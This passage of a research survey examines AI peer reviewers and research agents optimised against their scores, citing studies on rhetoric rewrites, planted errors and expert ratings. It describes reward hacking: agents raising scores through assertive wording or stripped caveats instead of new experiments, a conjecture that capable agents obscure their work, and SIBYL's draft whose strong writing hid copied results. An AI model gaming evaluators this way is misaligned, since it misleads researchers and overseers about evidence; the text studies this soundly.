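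Some checks of basic integrity are easy to justify, such as whether a paper's citations exist and whether its code reproduces its results. Hullman objects when tools go on to rank or reject papers by signals whose link to scientific value is uncertain, such as replication. A false result can replicate reliably if the test data leaked into the training data, and a real improvement can fail to replicate if the benchmark is too small to detect it.

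Hullman therefore asks developers to write down how a signal is supposed to inform a particular decision. The middle column of the table summarises an example from the paper, in which a tool repeats an analysis with many reasonable variations and counts how often the result holds. The last column is this reference's own attempt to write down how a review score is supposed to inform a gate.

| What to state | Robustness check | Gate based on an AI review score |
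|---|---|---|
| What the signal should reveal | Whether a technique really beats earlier ones | Whether the main claim would survive a rerun |
| Signal | Share of variations in which the result stays significant and in the same direction | Overall score from one version of one reviewer |
| Decision | Send papers with a low share to an expert, who may reject them | Discard drafts below "weak accept" |
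| Assumption | The variations are justified, address the same question and succeed more often when the claim is credible | Sound drafts score higher, even after the agent has seen earlier scores |
| How it could fail | The variations share a flawed benchmark | The reviewer can't see the code |
| How people could misread it | As the probability that the claim is true | As a human reviewer's score |
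| How authors could adapt | Avoid methods whose gains are uneven | Rewrite the abstract instead of repeating the experiment |

A signal that is useful for one decision can be useless for another. Hullman used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much two signals, statistical significance and a successful exact replication, would help someone make a decision. Both helped in judging whether an effect was large relative to the noise, but neither improved decisions about whether its reported direction was correct.

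Hullman accepts that such a statement neither proves that a tool works nor stops anyone from gaming it. It is useful because it gives critics something definite to test. Of the assumptions in the table, Goodhart's law casts doubt on the one about drafts written after the agent has seen earlier scores. A developer who had to write that assumption down might notice that nobody had checked it.

### Would a better reviewer remove the problem?

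A better reviewer would help, and sometimes a small improvement is enough. In the worked example, raising the weight on quality from 60% to 62% gives strong drafts a score of 0.634 and flashy ones 0.628. A strong draft then scores highest whenever there is one, and writing more drafts can only help.

But a much better reviewer can still fail when the agent selects from more drafts. If the scores stay the same but only one draft in 500 is flashy, instead of one in 50, expected quality is 0.89 with 10 drafts and 0.81 with 100, but it is back to 0.47 with 1,000. Making the error ten times rarer lets the agent write about ten times as many drafts before the same harm appears. Drafts are also getting cheaper to generate.

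It also matters what "better" means. Many developers try to match human scores more closely, which You and colleagues consider the wrong goal, since human reviewers short of time rely on proxies too. In their model, reviewers properly check a share v of papers and judge the rest by appearances. If each paper is either checked or not, the correlation between score and true value is

1 / √(1 + (1 − v)k)

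where k is the variance of the errors in judging by appearances divided by the variance of true value. (You and colleagues square the factor 1 − v, which would suit a score that averaged both kinds of judgement.) With k at 5, checking 10% of papers gives a correlation of 0.43 and checking 90% gives 0.82. An AI that imitates the scores doesn't change v, whereas one that reruns code or tests whether a result depends on a lucky random seed does.

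Reviewers and agents also change together. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that when a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start making their work harder to evaluate, because at some point this increases their reward more than improving the work does. This is unproved, but if it is true, an adequate reviewer may become inadequate as agents become more capable.

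Hullman doubts that any AI reviewer can be impossible to game, because no fixed list of detectable features defines good science. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the geocentric one but at first less accurate, so a reviewer that weighted accuracy heavily would have rejected it. Baumann and colleagues want a moratorium on AI-generated reviews until developers can show that their tools resist gaming. But a tool can be useful without resisting all gaming. A developer who plans to choose among five drafts needs a score that still predicts quality under that much selection, which is far easier to achieve and test than complete resistance.

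## What happens when papers are revised to raise AI review scores

Testing whether AI reviewers respond to a paper's writing or to its research requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (August 2026), using 120 submissions to ICLR 2026. (They are not the Li and colleagues who tested reviewer guidelines.) They took 20 papers from each of six bands of human scores, ranging from clear rejects to strong papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced 4,080 rewrites. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict one.

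### Opposite rewrites of the same paper

Most of the rewrites changed one aspect of the rhetoric at a time, in both directions. For novelty, a model wrote two versions from the original paper, one presenting its claims more assertively and the other more cautiously.

Li and colleagues compared each version with the original, using the same reviewer and the same prompt, so neither the paper's topic nor the reviewer's usual leniency could explain a difference. They also compared the two opposite versions with each other, because noisy scores move even when nothing has changed, and an unusually low one tends to rise. With the standard prompt, versions that put more emphasis on evidence gained 1.05 points on average if the original had scored between 1 and 3, but lost 0.19 if it had scored between 8 and 10. Call the original's score S₀ and the scores of the two rewrites S₊ and S₋. Then

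(S₊ − S₀) − (S₋ − S₀) = S₊ − S₋

Any luck in the original's score cancels, and so does any effect that both rewrites share, such as a general polish.

The rewrites may also have changed the papers' scientific content. Automatic checks confirmed that each rewrite kept the original's citations, cross-references, image files, code and most of the mathematics. But the rewriting models could still edit captions and tables and reinterpret results. They had instructions to preserve the reported values, comparisons and scientific meaning, but the automatic checks did not cover these. If a rewrite overstated a result, part of its score gain came from the changed claim rather than from style.

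### Which changes mattered

The table shows the average change from the original's overall score, across both prompts, both rewriting models and all five reviewers.

| Aspect of the writing | Version with more of it | Version with less of it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertive claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
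| Prominence of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of language | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

These effects are modest on a 10-point scale. For comparison, the five reviewers' scores for the original papers differed from the average human scores by 1.0 to 2.9 points, depending on the reviewer and the prompt. But the effects were consistent. For evidence, novelty and breadth, the version with more of that quality scored higher than the version with less on over 100 of the 120 papers. The effects were no smaller for strong papers than for weak ones.

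Small shifts in score can also move a paper across the acceptance threshold. Reviewers gave a 6 or higher, which counted as at least a weak accept, 13 percentage points more often to versions that emphasised the evidence than to versions that played it down. The difference for novelty was 12 points.

Making claims of novelty and breadth more cautious lowered scores more than making them bolder raised them. This is a problem for a research agent, which should narrow its claims to the settings it tested when an experiment turns out weaker than expected. These reviewers would have taken off about 0.3 points on average for that, so an agent that kept only revisions with higher scores might undo its own corrections.

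### The same rewrite, judged by different reviewers

Li and colleagues also had the models push all six aspects upward at once. Here all five reviewers judged the same rewritten papers:

| AI reviewer | GPT-5.5 rewrites, standard prompt | GPT-5.5 rewrites, strict prompt | Opus 4.8 rewrites, standard prompt | Opus 4.8 rewrites, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.23 | +0.70 |
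| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.46 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.12 | +0.28 | +0.47 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Average | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.29 | +0.46 |

Opus 4.8's rewrites raised scores from every reviewer, but with the strict prompt the gain from GPT-5 mini was more than four times the gain from Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.5's rewrites gained almost nothing on average, and Sonnet 5 scored them lower than the originals. The reviewers mostly agreed about which of two opposite versions was better, but not about whether either improved on the original.

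Further rewrites raised scores less than the first. A second pass by Opus 4.8 increased its average gain from 0.29 to 0.41 points with the standard prompt and from 0.46 to 0.62 with the strict one, and a third pass added little. After three passes, GPT-5.5's average gain was only 0.08 points with the standard prompt and 0.15 with the strict one.

In another variant, the rewriting model reviewed its own first rewrite and used that review to guide the second pass. On average, this did slightly worse than a second pass without a review. The comparison is rough because the two procedures started from separately generated first rewrites, but it gives no sign that the feedback helped. That would make sense if most of the objections called for new experiments, which the rewriting models could not run.

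The strict prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and instructed reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. It lowered the average score of the single-aspect rewrites by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, but barely changed the ranking of papers (the rank correlation between the two prompts was 0.86). It did not make the reviewers consistently less sensitive to rhetoric: the score gap between rewrites with more and less emphasis on evidence was 0.46 points with the standard prompt and 0.72 with the strict one. An instruction to ignore presentation therefore mostly shifted scores by a similar amount across papers, like the area-chair guidance that Qin and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2.

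These figures are averages over every rewrite, including those that lowered the score. An agent that tried several rewrites and kept the highest-scoring one would report larger gains, partly through luck. Most papers got only one review per reviewer and prompt, which is adequate for averages over 120 papers but gives little information about any single paper.

### One automatic rewrite

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper and an AI review of it, had the model rewrite the paper in a single pass, and sent the new version back to an AI reviewer. They tried 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewer on 60 ICLR 2026 papers, and the average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

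Baumann and colleagues argue that these gains were not improvements in quality. Most of the changes were stylistic, with more words of hedging and emphasis. The more substantial changes were mostly new interpretations that the experiments did not support, so a few of the papers may have become less accurate as their scores rose. The 0.45 points also do not measure the effect of style alone, because some of the revisions changed the papers' content.

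The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average similarity between their abstracts and introductions, measured with text embeddings, rose from 0.497 to 0.529. (Baumann and colleagues report 6,903 pairs of papers, which would take 118 papers, not 60, so the exact sample is unclear.)

Deliberate attempts to game AI reviews have gone further. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026), changes to presentation alone raised AI review scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10.

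### CycleResearcher and its reward

Some systems use AI reviews to revise papers or train models as part of their normal operation, without any intent to deceive. An early example is CycleResearcher, presented by Weng and colleagues at ICLR 2025, which used an AI reviewer called CycleReviewer to score generated papers. Training favoured the higher-scoring paper in each pair, and the process was repeated over further rounds.

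In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that CycleResearcher ran no new experiments while refining its papers. Refinement could therefore change the text without adding evidence. CycleReviewer also supplied the training reward, so a rise in its scores would show only that the training had worked as intended.

CycleReviewer was also a weak judge by current standards. Vats and colleagues used a language model to compare its reviews with those of their own AI reviewer. On technical accuracy, their reviewer won every comparison against the smaller version of CycleReviewer and 99.2% of those against the larger one. Although they were evaluating their own system, the margin is hard to dismiss.

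### AppliedScientist and a second opinion

AppliedScientist, a system from September 2026, starts with a paper and its code. It can search the literature, fix the implementation and run new experiments before updating the text. It must keep the paper's central contribution, and it records an objection as unresolved if the only way to meet it is to replace that contribution. Vats and colleagues ran the system for five rounds on 30 ICLR papers, of which 25 had been rejected and five were borderline accepts, at about $65 per paper.

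After each round, an AI reviewer read the new version without seeing earlier drafts or scores. The research agent saw the review, including the overall score, and used it to plan the next round. In the main condition, the agent worked from the original human reviews in the first round and from the AI reviewer's feedback in the other four. Vats and colleagues then had a held-out reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, score every version. The agent never saw its reviews.

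The guiding reviewer's average rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each, a gain of 1.16 points. The held-out Stanford reviewer's average rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65. The smaller gain is consistent with part of the improvement being due to luck or specific to the guiding reviewer, though the two reviewers may also use their scales differently.

Luck probably played a considerable part, because these figures use each paper's best revision and not its last. Vats and colleagues list the guiding reviewer's scores for ten randomly chosen papers, which average as follows:

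| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Round 1 | 5.0 |
| Round 2 | 5.1 |
| Round 3 | 5.8 |
| Round 4 | 5.7 |
| Round 5 | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

Choosing the best revision gives a gain of 1.3 points, while using the last gives 0.5. One paper started at 5 and then got 3, 6, 4, 5 and 5, so its gain of one point comes from a single round. Some of the 0.65-point gain in the Stanford result may also come from picking the highest of several noisy scores. This would be the case if Vats and colleagues chose each paper's best revision by the Stanford reviewer's own scores rather than the guiding reviewer's, but they do not specify which they used.

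Vats and colleagues conclude that the Stanford scores reflect "genuine gains in paper quality". That is plausible because the agent ran real experiments, but the scores alone can't establish it, since Mueller found that AI reviewers often share errors. Vats and colleagues report no human ratings of the revised papers. They also used the Stanford reviewer only in the main condition, so their finding that reviews helped the agent more than a fixed instruction to criticise its own work depends entirely on scores from the reviewer that wrote the reviews.

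The kinds of weakness that AppliedScientist resolved are better evidence that it did useful work. Vats and colleagues count 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, as resolved, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. If the agent had only learned to please its reviewer, complaints about novelty might have faded too, especially since the rhetoric study found that AI reviewers are sensitive to how a paper presents its novelty.

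The evidence that a revision fixed a weakness can still be thin. One revised paper, about hidden triggers that make image models misbehave, added a method for detecting the triggers. The method got a perfect score on a test set of only 15 queries. The AI reviewer called this the weakest part of the statistics but still gave the paper a 6 and recommended acceptance.

The costs also create a bad incentive. Baumann and colleagues' rewrite gained 0.45 points for 25 cents, while AppliedScientist gained 0.65 points from its held-out reviewer for $65. The comparison is crude because the papers and reviewers differed, but the rewrite gained well over 100 times as much per dollar. An agent with a limited budget that optimized only for its score would rewrite first and run experiments once rewriting stopped raising the score.

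Research agents commonly lack an outside check. Ding and colleagues classified nine of the systems in their survey as fully closed loops. Only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predated agents based on language models.

### A better-written paper with worse evidence

The rewriting experiments were supposed to keep the evidence the same. In SIBYL's failed replication, the evidence got worse while the writing improved. The project was about sparse autoencoders, which break down a neural network's internal activity into separate features. Wang and colleagues report that the writing score reached 8 out of 10 while the scores from two other internal reviewers, the supervisor and the critic, fell to 4.5 and 5.

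The files show why the scores were low. SIBYL had run seven variants of the method with five repetitions each, but some supposedly separate repetitions had produced byte-identical results on nine metrics. The paper gave the number of features as 16,384, but the run record listed 1,024. Of the features, 81.6% were inactive. The explained variance was negative, so the autoencoder reconstructed the data less accurately than a constant average would have. There was no control with matched sparsity, and the main summary of results covered only three of the seven variants.

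A reviewer with only the PDF could have noticed the missing control, but not the copied results or the wrong number of features. Most of the AI reviewers described so far work from the paper alone, so they could easily have given this draft a good score.

Wang and colleagues chose this single case as a warning, so it can't show how often writing and evidence diverge. The supervisor and the critic were also AI reviewers, and their scores moved in the right direction, so the case doesn't count against AI scores in general. None of the three reviewers was held out, but the verdict doesn't depend on their scores, because anyone with the files can compare them.

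### Does clearer writing deserve a higher score?

A higher score after a rewrite may be justified. Conferences ask reviewers to judge clarity, and reviewers can't give credit for a comparison they missed in an appendix. If a rewrite makes the strongest evidence easier to find, a reviewer may understand the paper better and reasonably raise its score. Li and colleagues accept that clarity is a legitimate criterion, and Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make a paper more readable.

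Some results in the rhetoric study fit this explanation poorly. Versions in simpler and more complex language got almost the same scores, although they should differ in readability. Changes in the overall score also correlated more strongly with changes in the contribution and soundness ratings than with changes in the presentation rating. The correlation with presentation was weak partly because several reviewers hardly ever changed that rating. But Qwen 3.5 Flash changed it about as much as the other ratings. With the standard prompt and GPT-5.5's rewrites, changes in its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.75 with changes in contribution and only 0.28 with changes in presentation. It seems to have rated the science higher because the writing was more confident.

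The lower AI review scores for cautious papers are even harder to justify on grounds of clarity. A paper that limits its claims to the settings it tested can be just as clear as one that generalises, and it is often more accurate.

How much clarity should count also depends on the decision. A conference is choosing papers for people to read, so it has good reason to prefer the clearer of two equally sound ones. A research agent deciding whether to continue a project has much less reason to do so, since it can fix the writing later for 25 cents. The extra half point from a rewrite may be fair at a conference, but it could lead the agent to continue the wrong project.

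### How to test for real improvement

A convincing test would need held-out reviewers, blinded experts and a check of the evidence. It should also specify in advance which version will be judged, such as the last one, so that nobody can pick a lucky score. It would help to compare papers that the agent may only rewrite with papers for which it may also run experiments, in order to separate better writing from better research.

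The held-out reviewers should come from different model families. Each expert should see only one version of a paper and should not know whether it is the original or a revision. The text itself can reveal this, as it would have in the revised paper on hidden triggers, which openly corrected its own earlier evaluation. Experts should also rate clarity separately from how well the evidence supports the claims. To check the evidence itself, someone has to compare the paper's numbers with the logs and rerun the main experiments.

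Suppose the guiding reviewer's score has gone up. The other results would then suggest different explanations:

| Held-out AI reviewers | Blinded experts | Evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | No change | The revision suited one reviewer, or the score was lucky |
| Higher | No change | No change | AI reviewers share a preference that experts don't |
| Higher | Higher for clarity only | No change | The same research, better written |
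| Higher | Higher for clarity and support | Stronger | Better research |
| Higher | Higher | Weaker | The writing hides a problem, as it could have in SIBYL's replication |

Human scores are noisy, so the number of papers matters. The ICLR figures in earlier sections imply that the noise in one reviewer's score has a variance of about 2.1. If k experts rate each version, the number of papers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of d points, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

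n = 7.8 × (2 × 2.1 / k) / d²

With three experts per version, detecting a gain of 0.65 points would take about 26 papers, slightly fewer than the 30 that Vats and colleagues used. Detecting a gain of 0.2 points, about the average for the combined rewrites in the rhetoric study, would take about 270 papers and more than 1,600 expert reviews. Both estimates are minimums because they don't account for revision helping some papers more than others.

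The evidence check doesn't need a large sample, because it can settle individual cases. In SIBYL's replication, comparing two result files would have shown that the repetitions were copies.

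## What the written objections are worth

Written objections can be useful even when the review's score is wrong. But some objections are false, trivial ones can crowd out serious ones, and a review may miss the paper's worst flaw.

Nguyen and colleagues tested AI reviewers that return comments instead of scores. They measured how often comment counts identified the weaker of two papers and how often the comments found planted errors. They also let the public try one of the programs.

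### Stronger and weaker papers

For the first test, Nguyen and colleagues used the conference papers whose comments they had counted. These dated from 2021 and 2022, so they were old enough to have collected citations. The citation comparison paired the most cited papers with rejected papers that never appeared elsewhere, and the decision comparison paired highlighted papers with rejected ones. An AI reviewer got a pair right if it left more comments on the weaker paper, and a tie counted as half.

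OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5 got 83.0% of pairs right. Reviewer3 and a single prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached 80%, and the best version of 'coarse reached 66%. The expensive models reviewed only 74 papers, so each comparison had just ten stronger and ten weaker papers:

| Basis of comparison | Pairs right, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 87% | 69–99% |
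| Conference decision | 66% | 40–89% |
| Human review scores | 94% | 80–100% |
| Combination | 84% | 64–98% |

The result for conference decisions could be chance. Most of the other comparisons are between the top and bottom of the range, but a research agent choosing between two of its own drafts would usually be comparing drafts much closer in quality.

Citations measure fame as well as quality. The models may have seen the best-known of these papers in training, along with praise for them, and a model that recognised a famous paper might have reviewed it more leniently. Labels based on citations can show that the number of comments is related to how a field received a paper, but not that any particular comment is true.

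### Planted errors

For the second test, a language model inserted errors into papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A second model removed changes that looked like typos or weren't really errors. An AI reviewer got credit for an error only if a comment quoted the altered passage and explained what was wrong with it. GPT-5.5's results on 24 papers were:

| Type of error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
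|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local mathematical errors | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% |

OpenAIReview probably did better on errors that need context because it keeps a running summary. The summary hardly helped with wrong signs or subscripts, and GPT-5.5 missed about half of those with or without it.

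Together, the six models that Nguyen and colleagues tried in OpenAIReview caught 83.3% of the errors, so the five models other than GPT-5.5 found about 41% of the errors it missed. Using all six also produces a much longer list of comments. On the conference papers from the first test, the models' average comment counts add up to 67 for a stronger paper and 86 for a weaker one, before merging duplicates.

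Planted errors are useful because testers already know what they are and don't have to rely on human reviewers to find them. But the test depends on the errors being genuine. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 by hand and judged 33 to be genuine, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. Errors written by a language model may also be easier for other language models to spot than the mistakes researchers make. And some of the most important weaknesses, such as a lack of originality, are hard to plant by changing a sentence.

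The success rate also depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers from astrophysics and machine learning. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%.

Zubeldia and colleagues also had the tools review clean copies of the papers, and the results show that a higher detection rate can come with more false alarms. The table gives GPT-5.5's results on astrophysics papers with three prompts. A criticism of a clean copy counts as a false alarm if it is definite and a panel of models or an automatic check found it clearly wrong.

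| Prompt | Planted errors caught | Criticisms that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| 471 words, listing four kinds of error to look for | 68.9% | 17.1% |
| 5,946 words of detailed instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% |

The middle prompt caught the most errors but also raised by far the most false alarms. Criticisms of the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these criticisms were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers.

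A model with access to tools may not use them. The coding agent Claude Code, run with the detailed instructions, could download papers from arXiv, an online archive, but never opened a cited paper during the astrophysics test. It caught 26.7% of the planted citation errors. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to retrieve the cited papers, and it caught 46.7%. On machine learning papers, this requirement made no clear difference, perhaps because the models had already learned the literature in training.

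### How many objections are correct?

User votes on Nguyen and colleagues' public version of OpenAIReview give some indication of its false alarms, which their planted-error test did not measure. The public version produced 1,360 reviews with 27,587 comments over thirteen weeks. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. These votes covered only 2.5% of the comments, so they may not reflect what most users thought.

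A language model sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason for the dislike. It classed 38.5% as false positives, 17.3% as trivial, and 15.2% as requests for an unreasonable amount of detail. In another 22.3% of cases, the comment seemed correct but the author had dismissed it.

Experts' judgements are better evidence than users' clicks. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, how much it mattered and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

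| Reviewer | Correct | Average importance (0–2) | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. Part of that advantage may come from a rule that limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a handicap for the AI reviewers, but it also made them choose which criticisms to make. A human reviewer who adds a few small corrections lowers the average importance of their criticisms without making the review less useful.

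A criticism's importance is also harder to judge than its correctness. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on importance only 60%.

The scientists most often complained that AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN normally keep internal. The scientists also often complained that AI reviewers said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. Anyone can catch the second kind of mistake by searching the paper, but catching the first takes knowledge of the field.

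### AI reviews against paid experts

The most favourable evidence for AI reviews comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used 124 papers that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a feedback service for drafts not yet submitted to a journal. The service pays outside experts to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

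The AI reviews were therefore compared with unusually good reviews. King and Worthington also work at the Harvard institute that developed rapidPeer, so they had little reason to make its reviewers look bad.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions, first with only the manuscript and the guidelines given to the human reviewers, and second with a prompt written for an AI reviewer and access to web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews. It listed the topics relevant to the paper before seeing either review, then judged both reviews on those topics. Former editors of major journals judged a sample of the pairs.

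The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every measure. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often.

The judges were not told which reviews were AI-written, but the style could still have influenced them, because AI judges can prefer AI-written text. King and Worthington therefore also ran a test in which they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The editors are a further safeguard, although they may also have recognised the AI's prose.

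Neither precaution deals with differences in coverage. A judge who goes through a list of topics may favour a review that covers all of them over one that spends two pages on the paper's fatal flaw. That is reasonable for rapidPeer, which asks its reviewers to be comprehensive, but an editor deciding whether to publish might prefer the second review. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers.

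They cite two other comparisons, which point in opposite directions. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. In Zancanaro and colleagues' study at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review, and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Different models and prompts could explain much of the disagreement, since changing only the model shifted the detection rate by about 50 points in Zubeldia and colleagues' audit.

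King and Worthington's finding on incorrect claims also seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result that the best human reviewers were correct more often than AI. King and Worthington used a newer model, and Kim and colleagues compared AI with the best of several human reviewers. The two teams may also have counted different things as errors. According to *PremiseCheck* (2026), many of the comments that Kim and colleagues' experts marked as incorrect were errors of judgement rather than fact. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. This would expose a false statement about a paper but could easily miss an unreasonable demand.

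### The right flaw with the wrong weight

A review can identify the right flaw and still mislead the author about how much it matters. Jin (April 2026) examined this problem in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, using 48 conference papers on AI safety, half of them accepted. Jin used the area chairs' final reasoning to identify which of the human reviewers' concerns had decided each paper's outcome. Of the 670 concerns, 79 were decisive, or about three per rejected paper.

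Jin then compared these with the concerns raised by four AI reviewers, two of which each ran on two models. The table shows one version of each reviewer.

| AI reviewer | Human concerns found, rejected papers | Decisive concerns found, rejected papers | AI concerns marked decisive, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt (Claude Opus) | 44% | 68% | 49% |
| Earlier AI Scientist reviewer (Claude Opus) | 44% | 65% | 36% |
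| OpenAIReview (Claude Opus) | 17% | 22% | 37% |
| MARG, a multi-agent reviewer (GPT-4o) | 27% | 31% | 10% |

The single-prompt reviewer found the most decisive concerns, but it marked nearly the same share of its concerns as decisive on accepted papers (49%) as on rejected ones (52%). Its severity labels therefore did almost nothing to help an author tell a fatal problem from a fixable one. On one accepted paper, the AI reviewer called a metric's lack of formal validation fatal, while the human reviewers raised it as a moderate concern, which the authors later resolved.

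A review can also understate a serious flaw. On one paper, the AI Scientist reviewer found 64% of the concerns human reviewers raised, but it played down a major problem with the method and exaggerated a minor one with the presentation. An author who worked through its list in order of severity would have started with the wrong problem.

MARG's low figure of 10% is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because it partly reflects the many minor concerns MARG raised. The figure rises to 28% if you count only the three concerns it rated most severe on each paper. For the single-prompt and AI Scientist reviewers running on Claude Opus, at least 90% of the top three concerns were marked decisive, even though these were accepted papers.

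With Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAIReview caught 68.1% of the errors Nguyen and colleagues planted, but in Jin's study, also with a Claude Opus model, it found only about a fifth of the decisive concerns. On one rejected paper, it missed every decisive concern and wrote about notation. A program that checks a paper passage by passage can be good at finding mistakes in individual sentences and still miss the reason reviewers reject the paper.

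Jin's percentages are approximate. Three of the four programs don't label severity consistently, so Jin used a language model to infer it from the wording of their reviews. Jin also treats every concern about an accepted paper as non-decisive, although conferences sometimes accept papers with serious flaws. These choices affect how often a reviewer appears to exaggerate, but they don't easily explain why the single-prompt reviewer was equally severe on accepted and rejected papers.

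### Are AI reviewers too alike?

In an ICML 2026 position paper, Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers are so similar that relying on them would narrow the range of feedback authors receive. This claim is largely compatible with the evidence that models disagree about scores and catch different errors, when scores, topics and specific errors are compared separately.

AI reviewers' scores agree moderately with one another and much less with human reviewers' scores. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.15. The correlation between AI reviewers was almost the same at Agents4Science, and it is low enough for two models to disagree substantially about a particular paper.

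Baumann and colleagues' main evidence is the similarity of the reviews' text, which they measured using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and wording). On 60 ICLR papers, two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews.

AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human reviews were, with an average similarity of 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.47 for people. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in the human reviews of more than 1%. The difference in similarity was much smaller among real ICLR 2026 reviews, which averaged 0.486 if they were fully AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise.

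Embeddings can't separate what a review criticises from how it is written, so two reviews that find different flaws could still look alike because they share stock phrases. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared topics more directly by sorting the weaknesses in human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 papers into 14 themes. Criticisms of the theoretical analysis, the benchmarks and the novelty of the method were common in both. Missing comparisons with baselines came up more often in the AI reviews, and computational cost came up more often in the human ones.

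Two AI reviews may share a theme but make different criticisms, such as when both list missing baselines but name different ones. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted how often the two made the same point about the same part of the paper. This happened in 20.9% of pairings between AI reviewers and 3.4% of pairings between human reviewers.

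That sixfold difference exaggerates how much more alike the AI reviewers were, because their lists were shorter. Two AI reviews of average length have about four criticisms each, which makes about 18 pairings, and 20.9% of those is almost four matches. Two human reviews have about nine criticisms each, which makes about 77 pairings, and 3.4% of those is between two and three matches. By this rough calculation from averages, AI reviewers would share up to about 90% of their criticisms and human reviewers up to about 30%, which is still a threefold difference.

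Models from different companies also caught different errors among those planted by Nguyen and colleagues, but they missed many of the same ones. Together, the six models caught 83.3% of the errors. They would have caught over 99% if they had missed errors independently of one another. Some of the shared misses may have been too hard for any model, or not real errors in the first place.

Adding another AI reviewer is a reasonable way to catch more technical mistakes, but a poor substitute for a person with different concerns. Nguyen and colleagues grouped comments by content and found that people had written 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. In Kim and colleagues' study, three AI reviewers together commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer criticised, but made only 46.3% of the human reviewer's criticisms.

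AI reviewers also made points that human reviewers had missed. In Kim and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the experts judged 82% of those correct.

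## Using objections to direct work without optimising the score

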